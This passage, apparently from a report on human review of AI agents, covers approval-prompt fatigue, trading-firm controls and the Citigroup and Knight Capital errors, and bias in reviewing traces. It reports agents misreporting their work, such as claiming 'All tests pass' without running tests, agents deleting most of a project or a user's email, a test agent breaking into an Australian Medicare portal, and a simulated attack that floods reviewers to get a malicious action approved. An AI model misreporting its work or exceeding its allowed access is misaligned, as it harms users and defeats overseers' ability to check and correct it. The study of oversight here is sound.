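A simplified example shows why escalating everything does worse. Suppose the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue. A person with C = 25 who reviews all 125 actions catches every dangerous one in the first 25, 60% on average in the next 39 and 20% in the last 61. That averages 48%, so 52% of the dangerous actions get through. Now suppose an imaginary guard escalates only 80 actions, including 70 of the 83 dangerous ones. The other 13 dangerous actions run without review, but the person's average reliability rises to 64.5%, so only about 25 of the 70 get through. The total is 38 out of 83, or 46%, because the reviewer's better attention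 more than makes up for the guard's mistakes. Turan's figures differ because they use an actual guard's scores and depend on where each action came in the queue.

In this model, an extra review does harm only by pushing later actions further down the queue. If the tired reviewer could check the 80 most suspicious actions first and then the other 45, they would catch two or three more dangerous actions and lose nothing. Live approval doesn't allow this, because prompts arrive in the order the agent works. Someone reviewing staged actions can sort them by risk and can also take breaks, which the model doesn't include.

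The result also depends on the assumption that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers do and that the true share of danger let through would therefore be higher, but says the shape of the curve is what matters. However, the shape can change too. The next table uses the same imaginary guard and lowers only the reviewer's starting reliability. Fatigue still sets in after 25 reviews and reduces reliability at the same rate, to a minimum of 0.2.

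| Reliability of a fresh reviewer | Danger let through, all 125 reviewed | Danger let through, 80 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 46% |
| 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 20% | 80% | 83% |

Escalating fewer actions no longer helps if the reviewer catches 60% when fresh, about the hit rate in Yan's experiment. If the reviewer catches only 20% even when fresh and can't get any worse, escalating everything is slightly better. These results depend largely on how fatigue reduces reliability. If it reduced every reviewer's reliability by the same proportion, so that the 60% reviewer fell to 12%, escalating fewer actions would still be slightly better, letting through 67% instead of 71%.

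Escalating fewer actions looks much better when harmful actions are rare. Two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, whereas the earlier example had 5 harmful actions in 1,000. Someone with C = 25 who reviewed all 1,000 in one sitting would let through about 76% of the harm. A guard as good as Ana would escalate 24 actions, 4 of them harmful, and a perfect fresh reviewer would catch all four, letting through 20% of the harm. Even if the fresh reviewer catches just 60%, using the guard lets through 52% instead of 79%. But Turan's guard was not nearly that good on the difficult cases it was given. It had to escalate nearly every safe action to avoid missing any dangerous one.

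These results come from a simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and says the result follows from that assumption. One author also labelled all 125 actions and chose many of them because they were ambiguous or disguised. When an AI model labelled the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, it labelled 87 safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and 45 safe as the "cautious" one. The simulation shows that asking for more approvals could make an agent less safe, but organisations shouldn't take 64% as a target.

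The model also treats every review as equally tiring, whether or not the action turned out to be dangerous, so it leaves out learned distrust. If needless prompts also lead people to expect the next one to be needless, escalating harmless actions does more harm than Turan estimates.

An attacker can deliberately tire a reviewer to get a harmful agent action approved. Turan cites research on security operations centres, where analysts sort through automated alerts about possible intrusions, and describes it as well established that attackers can flood analysts with alerts to hide the one that matters. In a simulation of this attack on agent review, an attacker hides one malicious action among routine ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard escalates 26%, the reviewer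 still catches the malicious action after about 100 routine ones. With 250 routine actions, the attacker has an 80% chance of success against either guard.

### From too many prompts to none

People who tire of approval prompts can turn them off, and then they catch no harmful actions before they run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files. Failures of user review played a part in 105 of them, either because the user had turned on automatic approval (the "YOLO mode" of the title) or because the prompt did not show what a command would do. The paper concludes that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

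That fits both overload and learned distrust. A session can involve hundreds of prompts, and reading one achieves little if it doesn't show which files will change. Some products also let users turn off similar prompts from within a prompt. In one example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex showed a long script that would replace a word in a file, along with an option to allow it and not be asked again about that editing command. A user who chose that option to avoid reading similar scripts would also be allowing later edits that might be riskier.

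The reports are better evidence of how people get into trouble than of how often they do. Most came from the issue trackers of software projects, and people who switched off their prompts and had no problems had little reason to post there. In 83 of the reports, the weakness described had not yet been shown to cause harm. An AI agent also did much of the sorting by cause, although the researchers checked its labels by hand.

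Strict protection, like too many prompts, can end up leaving an agent's actions unchecked. One user of the coding tool Cursor wanted an agent to delete duplicate files, but a setting blocked deletion. The user turned the setting off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

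## How trading firms divide checks between live and later

Unlike the Cursor user, who could switch off the block on deletions as soon as it got in the way, traders at banks face some limits they can't switch off. Their firms use software that places orders faster than anyone can read them, so US and European rules require checks at several points, some before an order reaches the market and some after the trade is complete.

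| Check | Who or what decides | How fast | What people can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Software, using a preset number | Before the order leaves the firm | Everything |
| Warning | The trader placing the order | Seconds | Everything, if the trader cancels |
| Live monitoring | The trader and a separate risk team | Alerts within five seconds, then however long people take | Orders that have not yet traded |
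| Kill switch | A person with access to it | At once, when someone uses it | Orders that have not yet traded |
| Trade cancellation | An official at an exchange or regulator | Usually within 30 minutes | Trades at prices far from the market |
| Surveillance | Software, then compliance staff | The next trading day or later | Usually nothing about the trade itself |

### Limits that a trader can't override

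The main US rule on checks before trading is the market access rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, introduced it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that reject an order if it would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep exclusive control of the financial limits, so customers can't loosen them.

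The EU's equivalent, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), adds a throttle that automatically disables a trading algorithm after it has acted a set number of times, until a designated staff member turns it back on. Such a throttle could have paused Yue's email agent after its first 20 deletions, even if nobody had noticed anything wrong.

A firm sometimes has a good reason to place an order that breaks a limit. The EU rule allows this for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, if the risk management team verifies it and a designated person authorises it. The Cursor user, by contrast, lifted the block for every later deletion too.

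Hard limits work instantly and don't get tired, but they only catch mistakes that show up in a number. Someone could easily cap an AI agent's payments or deletions the same way. Such a cap wouldn't have stopped the agent from sending report.csv to the auditor.

### One pop-up with 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the trader created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The FCA and another British regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the bank a total of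 £61.6 million, largely over this incident.

The trader did check the total, but looked at only one field, which multiplied the number of units by the index price. A data feed had failed, and the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that 65 of them were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings, which the trader could override. One soft warning should have shown the order's total value, but instead showed a message that the value could not be found because market data were missing. The options were "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without reading the whole list.

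The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order anyway. A second pop-up then showed the total value of the rest, about $196 billion, and asked the trader to confirm it. The trader clicked "OK". The long list of warnings can't fully explain the mistake, because this second screen displayed a figure more than 3,000 times the intended one. The trader had already checked the total and seen the expected number, which may have made the confirmation seem like a formality.

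The software was set to send the remaining sell orders to the market in small slices over the rest of the day, which gave other controls and the bank's staff time to act.

| What happened to the order | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped it | 58 | $248 billion |
| System rejected it because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
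| Automatic controls suspended it after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing had stopped it when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of Citigroup's order by value, while the warnings that relied on the trader's judgment stopped none of it. The bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of an order since 2013, and by the time of the incident the limit was $4 billion. The FCA says the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order, and Citigroup added one there 11 days later. But $4 billion is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. An order with one extra zero would have passed under that limit, and catching it would again have depended on someone reading a warning.

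Firms also have to keep their limits up to date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. A 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

### What the monitoring desks saw

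Under the EU rule, the trader in charge of an algorithm must watch its trading as it happens, and so must a risk team that does not report to that trader. Their software must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

Citigroup's system produced 284 alerts for staff within about six seconds, one for each order worth more than $25 million. But the desk that normally dealt with such alerts had handed over to another desk at 8:48 because of planned leave. The covering desk usually watched clients' orders and did not escalate the alerts. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The covering staff phoned trading desks and checked the news to find out why, while answering clients' questions about the fall. They did not learn that Citigroup was involved until a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the order.

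A second monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the PRA. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake first. At 9:07 the trader checked a separate risk screen, expecting a position of just over $1 billion, but it showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, saw the error and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30. The trader had approved the $196 billion order, then recognised the problem from its results 11 minutes later. A position that has the wrong sign and keeps growing may be easier to notice than a large number on a confirmation screen, though one case can't establish this.

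In an earlier incident at Citigroup, staff responded sensibly to one alert and still made things worse. In May 2018, a client wanted to transfer about 3.5 million shares in a company from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell that many shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Monitoring staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted the first part, for 2 million shares. They did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

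The monitoring tool did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size, so staff worked through the alerts in sequence. Citigroup's internal review recommended ranking alerts by value and urgency. That would help staff reach important alerts sooner, but they would also need to see which orders were related.

### Stopping a fault before explaining it

The EU rule also requires a kill switch that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. A related chapter of the regulation, *General Organisational Requirements*, requires that compliance staff always have access to the switch or be able to contact someone who does. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, so any delay in using it can be expensive.

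Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 when its system kept trading for about 45 minutes while staff tried to fix a fault, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the missed server, the setting still activated Power Peg. That feature was supposed to stop sending orders once it had traded enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested it. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' requests had been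 filled.

The first sign of trouble was a series of 97 emails that an internal system at Knight sent to a group of staff, starting at 8:01. The emails mentioned the order router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards. Even someone who had read one might not have understood it, because Power Peg had been out of use for nine years.

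When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account whose holdings included trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any trading. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, gave no automatic alerts, and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. Because the account combined positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the large positions were coming from.

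The technology team tried to find the fault without disconnecting the system. It removed the new code from the seven servers where the installation had worked. Undoing the latest change was reasonable, but it made things worse because new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades and held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If those positions had built up evenly in the account, they would have passed its $2 million limit in about a second. An automatic stop at that limit could have halted trading long before a person understood what was happening.

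Within minutes, Knight's staff probably had enough information to stop the system but not to diagnose the fault. To stop it, they needed to know only that Knight was trading far more than its customers had asked for. To diagnose the fault, they had to find a missed server, a reused setting and a defect in code that nobody used any more. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

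Disconnecting Knight's router, which handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, would also have held up legitimate orders. An employee who disconnects a system without knowing the cause of a fault may have to defend the decision later, so firms have good reason to set the conditions in advance. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the fault continued, far more than a brief interruption would probably have cost.

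Some stops need a little diagnosis. The Citigroup trader had to find the right order before cancelling it, and the EU rule requires firms to be able to trace every order to the algorithm and the trader or client responsible. But someone who can't tell which part of a system is at fault can still stop all of it, as Yue did when she killed the processes on her computer without needing to know why the agent had ignored her.

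### Which trades an exchange will cancel

Exchanges cancel trades only in limited circumstances, because the other party may already have made further trades that depend on them. The US rule for off-exchange trades in listed shares is *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. A senior FINRA official decides whether to cancel a trade, generally within 30 minutes of learning about it and at the latest by the start of trading the next day.

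The decision depends mainly on how far the trade's price was from a reference price, usually the price of the previous trade. For trades open to this kind of review during market hours, the gap has to be at least 10% for shares priced at $25 or less and 3% for those above $50. If an event affects 20 or more stocks, the threshold is 30%. Numerical thresholds let officials decide quickly, because they don't have to work out what the trader intended or what went wrong.

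Exchanges also leave most of the trades from a large mistake in place. After the Knight incident, the New York Stock Exchange reviewed irregular trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, where prices were at least 30% away from the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). investingLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022) reports that Nasdaq reviewed the trades on its Nordic markets after Citigroup's mistake and said it saw no reason to cancel any. A cancellation rule based on price does little about an error like Citigroup's, which was in the size of its order.

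Cancelling trades is simpler when everything after a certain moment is suspect. In July 2025, a fault at Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges stopped them from sending out information about orders. Markets Media's *Nasdaq Nordic Cancels Equity, ETP & Equity Derivatives Trades* (2025) reports that Nasdaq cancelled every trade in shares and several other products in Stockholm, Helsinki and Iceland from 17:00:08 onwards, so it did not have to judge each trade separately. Restoring a folder to its state before an agent started work likewise avoids the need to judge each change.

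US regulators have also come to rely less on cancelling trades, as automatic checks before a trade have replaced much of the human judgment that used to come afterward. A rule change that FINRA (2022) proposed, which took effect that October, narrowed when FINRA would review a trade. Most shares now have price bands during market hours, which are meant to prevent trades too far from recent prices. An official can generally review a trade in those shares only if the bands were unavailable or failed, or in a few other special cases.

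A firm that can't cancel its trades can still reverse their effect by buying back what it sold, or selling what it bought, at the current price. Citigroup lost about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold, and Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. Trading mistakes are therefore more recoverable than many of an agent's mistakes, such as sending a private message to the wrong person.

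### Surveillance of completed trades

Firms also search their completed trades and orders for signs of market manipulation, which may only show up in a pattern of many orders. The EU rule requires an automated system that covers all of a firm's orders and can replay them. The system must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that next day if people do part of the work. Staff pass suspicious cases to the compliance department, which may report them to the regulator. By then it would usually be too late to cancel the trades under a timetable like FINRA's, but the firm or the regulator can still investigate the trader and prevent further abuse.

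A regulator can also see patterns that no single firm can. The FCA combines data from many firms to look for insider dealing and manipulation. A live reviewer at one bank would not have the other firms' data, however long they spent on each order.

It is hard to find reliable public figures on how many surveillance alerts are false or how long alerts wait for review. The EU rule requires firms to check every year how well their systems minimise both false alerts and missed cases, but sets no acceptable rate for either. Surveillance staff therefore cannot be scored as doctors could be with Park and colleagues' data.

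The FCA fined the same Citigroup business £12.6 million over its surveillance for market abuse, saying the firm had been late in fully implementing new requirements (*Final Notice*, 2022). The fine is evidence of gaps in the system, but it doesn't show how well staff judged the alerts they did receive.

A firm has more reason to reduce false alerts, which take up staff time, than to look for missed cases, which create no work unless someone else discovers them. A filter that removes too many alerts can therefore look like an improvement. Citigroup's second monitoring team used such a filter in live monitoring.

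Banks may now hand some of this review to AI agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that closes low-scoring surveillance alerts, records its reasons and passes on any that involve a restricted security or an unfamiliar pattern. This could shorten the queue, but people would need to check a sample of the closed alerts, because otherwise nobody would find abuse with a low score.

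Hsu and colleagues also propose using records of past approvals to test whether live approval works. They would count an agent as subject to human approval only if its logs show that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what it proposes. They also suggest planting incorrect proposals and intercepting any that a reviewer approves. The planted errors would be the better test, because a rejection rate is a poor measure of skill. Citigroup could have run a similar test on its pop-ups before May 2022 by checking how often traders overrode the warnings without scrolling and whether they noticed an order of the wrong size.

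## What review after the fact catches, misses and distorts

Banks review completed trades because the rules require it. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues mostly reviewed an agent's finished work by choice, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Experiments show that people miss many hidden faults in finished work even without time pressure, and that knowing how a decision turned out distorts their judgment of that decision.

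### How developers check finished work

How closely the developers checked the code depended on what it was for. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Some found an agent's code slower to read than their own, and they had to review it again after every correction because the agent might also have changed something else.

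Many developers took shortcuts to save effort. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and the agent's plan as a fair account of what it had done. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. When the work involved a programming language or library they didn't know, they tended to trust the agent. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed.

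These shortcuts are only as good as the evidence behind them. Testing is useful if someone has thought carefully about what could go wrong, but developers often ask the agent to write the tests too. Two agents can also agree because they make the same mistake.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, which leave more to review at the end, so developers may now rely on shortcuts even more.

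### Why people passed faulty code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's code is wrong but passes the supplied checks. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not detect.

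The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read, edit and run the code, question the agent, and hand in the work when they were satisfied. They were reviewing finished work before its release, with no countdown.

Even without time pressure, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

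In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got towards finding and fixing it.

| Where the review failed | Defects missed |
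|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made extra checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Total | 43 |

More than half of the misses came after generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. Participants skipped extra checking in only six cases, so telling them to check more would have done little by itself. They needed to work out what could be wrong and then test for it. Participants recognised 32 of the 71 defects (45%), so reviewers who only had to reject bad work, without repairing it, would have done slightly better.

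People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This doesn't show that spending longer would have helped, because anyone who found a defect also had to fix it and retest the code. Time was also a poor guide to success across tasks. People averaged 8.7 minutes on a timetable task, where only one of 12 resolved the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where nine of 12 did. In the drift-diffusion model, a generic check is like reading with a drift rate, v, close to zero, so more checking takes longer without improving accuracy much.

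Confidence was also a poor guide to whether people had resolved a defect, as it was only slightly higher when they had. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the one they resolved. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough. An organisation would learn more by asking reviewers what they tested than how sure they are.

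Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

After participants saw how well their solutions to the first three tasks had performed, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they chose more relevant ones and were better at recognising what the results meant. Everyone received this feedback, so practice could explain some of the gain. The feedback also alerted people to traps in the tasks, as one participant said afterwards.

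Some of this extra suspicion may fade quickly. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that people miss more when problems are rare.

The 39% figure could be too high or too low for real work. A third of the tasks had silent defects, far more than most reviewers would meet, which probably made participants more suspicious, but some said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so another set of defects could have given a very different average. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants wrongly changed correct code, and without that false-alarm rate, readers can't calculate the participants' sensitivity (d').

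### What an agent's own report leaves out

Participants in that experiment could see the whole of a short program, but after a longer job, a developer may read only the agent's closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 recorded sessions from real software projects. The logging software recorded each action independently of the agent, so the agent could not leave anything out of the log.

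On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions, and its report made four claims. The researchers also asked a language model to infer from each report what kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. Its lists had an average agreement score of 0.20 with the logs, where 1 is a perfect match.

These figures partly reflect how the researchers counted. They matched each claim to at most one action, so a report that said "modified 39 files" would get credit for one edit. With four claims and 59 actions, a report could not score above 7%. A useful summary also has to leave most things out, since reviewers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. The study doesn't show how often reports omitted the actions reviewers most needed to know about, but someone who reads only the report can't tell which actions are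 missing.

Reports were also 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code. That difference is too small for a reviewer to use as a warning sign.

On average, agents dropped 28% of the steps they had said they would take. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (a correlation of about 0.55). If this pattern holds, a developer who compares the report with the plan may find that they agree even though the agent did something else.

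This correlation may overstate the problem, because both measures depend on the same log. A log with few kinds of action would match both the plan and the report poorly, which would raise both measures even if the agent had not shaped its report to fit the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but that doesn't fully remove this effect.

They also used an AI model to compare claims in the reports with the logs and measure how many were unsupported. When they checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56%. The model had judged 67% of the claims supported, while they judged 36% supported, so they drew no conclusions from this measure. The 36% does not apply to claims in general, because the sample contained only claims that simple matching rules could not settle.

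One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another said it had pushed its changes to a shared copy of the project, but the log contained no push command. A reviewer can catch errors like these by checking the log for the action that would have produced the claimed result. Several research groups have built tools that link claims to log entries.

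### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

A later reviewer usually knows how things turned out, which helps in finding damage. But even with a complete log, this knowledge makes it harder to judge whether someone should have approved the action, because that person did not know the outcome.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of four other groups a different outcome. Everyone then estimated, based on the account, how likely each outcome had been.

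People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who thought the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still overestimated its likelihood.

Later research has repeatedly found hindsight bias, though the effect is usually modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

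Suppose that in January an agent's owner approved the deletion of a message that held the only copy of a lease. Anyone investigating in March knows that the message mattered, so the permission prompt will probably look more suspicious to them than it did to the owner. They may blame the owner for missing a danger that the prompt gave little sign of. The same bias can affect the answer keys for tests of reviewers, because experts who know which past actions caused harm may label cases as obvious that were not obvious at the time.

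Thinking about how things could have gone differently can reduce hindsight bias. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) told neuropsychologists which of three diagnoses was correct for a patient, then asked how likely they would have thought each one beforehand. Fewer showed the bias if they first had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been right. But in *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently showed more bias, apparently because ten were hard to think of. An investigator should probably write down only one or two reasons why approval seemed sensible at the time.

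Outcome bias, a related problem, is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students. In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a man with heart disease. The operation would relieve the man's pain and probably extend his life, but it killed 8% of patients. Students rated the decision more highly if the man survived than if he died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. Most of those asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

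Doctors also let the outcome sway their judgment when they review each other's work. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. For each case the researchers wrote a second version that changed only whether the harm was temporary or permanent, and each reviewer saw one version. Changing the harm from temporary to permanent lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The severity of the harm had a clear effect in 15 of the 21 cases.

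A bad result can be legitimate evidence of a bad decision if the record is incomplete, and the anaesthetists may have suspected errors that the case notes left out. But a shift of about 30 points is large when the notes describe exactly the same care.

Outcome bias also hides bad decisions that turn out well. Suppose 100 people each let an agent delete a folder without checking the contents, and two of the folders contain something important. A reviewer who judges by results will criticise two people and pass the other 98, even though all 100 took the same risk. Those 98 may then keep approving deletions without checking, and a later one may do serious damage.

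The simplest remedy is to hide the outcome at first. A reviewer could see the prompt and the trace up to the moment of approval, record whether to allow the action, and only then learn what happened. This works for judging a person's decision or improving a permission prompt, but it would not suit a search for lost files, where the reviewer needs to know the outcome.

Replaying events slowly can also make them look more deliberate. In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (2016), Caruso, Burns and Converse showed people security footage of a fatal shooting or video of hard tackles in American football, either at normal speed or in slow motion. In four experiments with 1,610 people, slow motion made the action seem more intentional, even when viewers knew how much time had passed. This was partly because they felt the person had more time to act. In four more experiments with 2,737 people,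 seeing the footage at both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it.

For *The Impact of Video Speed on the Decision-Making Process of Sports Officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) showed football incidents to 88 elite referees. Slow motion did not noticeably change how accurately they decided whether a foul had occurred, but it led even these experts to give harsher punishments.

Reading a trace is a little like watching a video in slow motion. An investigator may spend an hour on a sequence of prompts that a user answered in two minutes, and may then feel that the user had plenty of time to think. Nobody seems to have tested this with agent traces. A trace could easily show when each prompt appeared and how quickly the user answered, but the video experiments suggest that this would only partly correct the impression.

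### How many actions someone has to review

Agents often take far more actions than anyone can review, so an organisation may check a random sample. If a share p of actions is harmful and the reviewer has a hit rate of h, the chance of catching at least one harmful action among n is

P(at least one catch) = 1 − (1 − p × h)ⁿ

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer needs to sample about 3,000 actions to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful one. A reviewer who catches 39% of harmful actions, like the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, has a 69% chance of catching one in that sample and would have to check about 7,600 actions to reach 95%. At a minute each, that would take more than three weeks of full-time work, without allowing for fatigue.

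On average, the reviewer would make three catches in those three weeks. If the reviewer also had Ana's false-alarm rate of 2%, they would raise about 150 false alarms, which someone would have to investigate.

The hit rate also matters when reviewers find nothing harmful in a sample. If a perfect reviewer finds nothing in 3,000 actions, the organisation can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful. If the reviewer catches only 39% of harmful actions, the organisation can be equally confident only that fewer than about one in 400 is harmful. An organisation that doesn't know its reviewers' hit rate can't tell how reassuring a clean sample is, which is another reason to plant known bad actions.

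The formula also assumes that harmful actions occur independently, but an agent that goes wrong often does so many times in a row, as Yue's did. Suppose each session has 60 actions, and harmful ones always come in runs of ten within a single session. At the same base rate, about one session in 167 contains a run. Reviewing 50 whole sessions would still mean reading 3,000 actions, but the chance of seeing a harmful one would be only 26%. Picking 3,000 actions from different sessions would restore the 95% chance, but the reviewer would then lack the context needed to spot something like the contents of report.csv.

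A random sample is a good way to estimate how often an agent causes harm, but a poor way to find most of the harm. If an agent takes a million actions and 1,000 are harmful, a reviewer who checks a random 7,600 will miss about 99% of the harmful ones. Reviewers can find many more by choosing which actions to check, if the dangerous ones are easy to recognise. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched a list of commands that can't easily be undone, such as deleting a folder. Someone could review all 1,148 in less time than a random sample of 3,000, which would include only about ten of them. But a search like this will miss a deletion hidden inside a script with a harmless name.

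### A breach that took 54 days to find

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

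| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness in its website | 4 |

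OpenAI found the breach while looking back through old training and test runs, not through a routine check. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company had begun this review after learning that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a US technology company. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, which fits the table after allowing for time zones. Without the earlier incident, the breach might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

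It took 54 of the 88 days to find the breach, and most of the remaining 34 passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. It then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon apologised and promised to notify those affected immediately in future, even with partial information.

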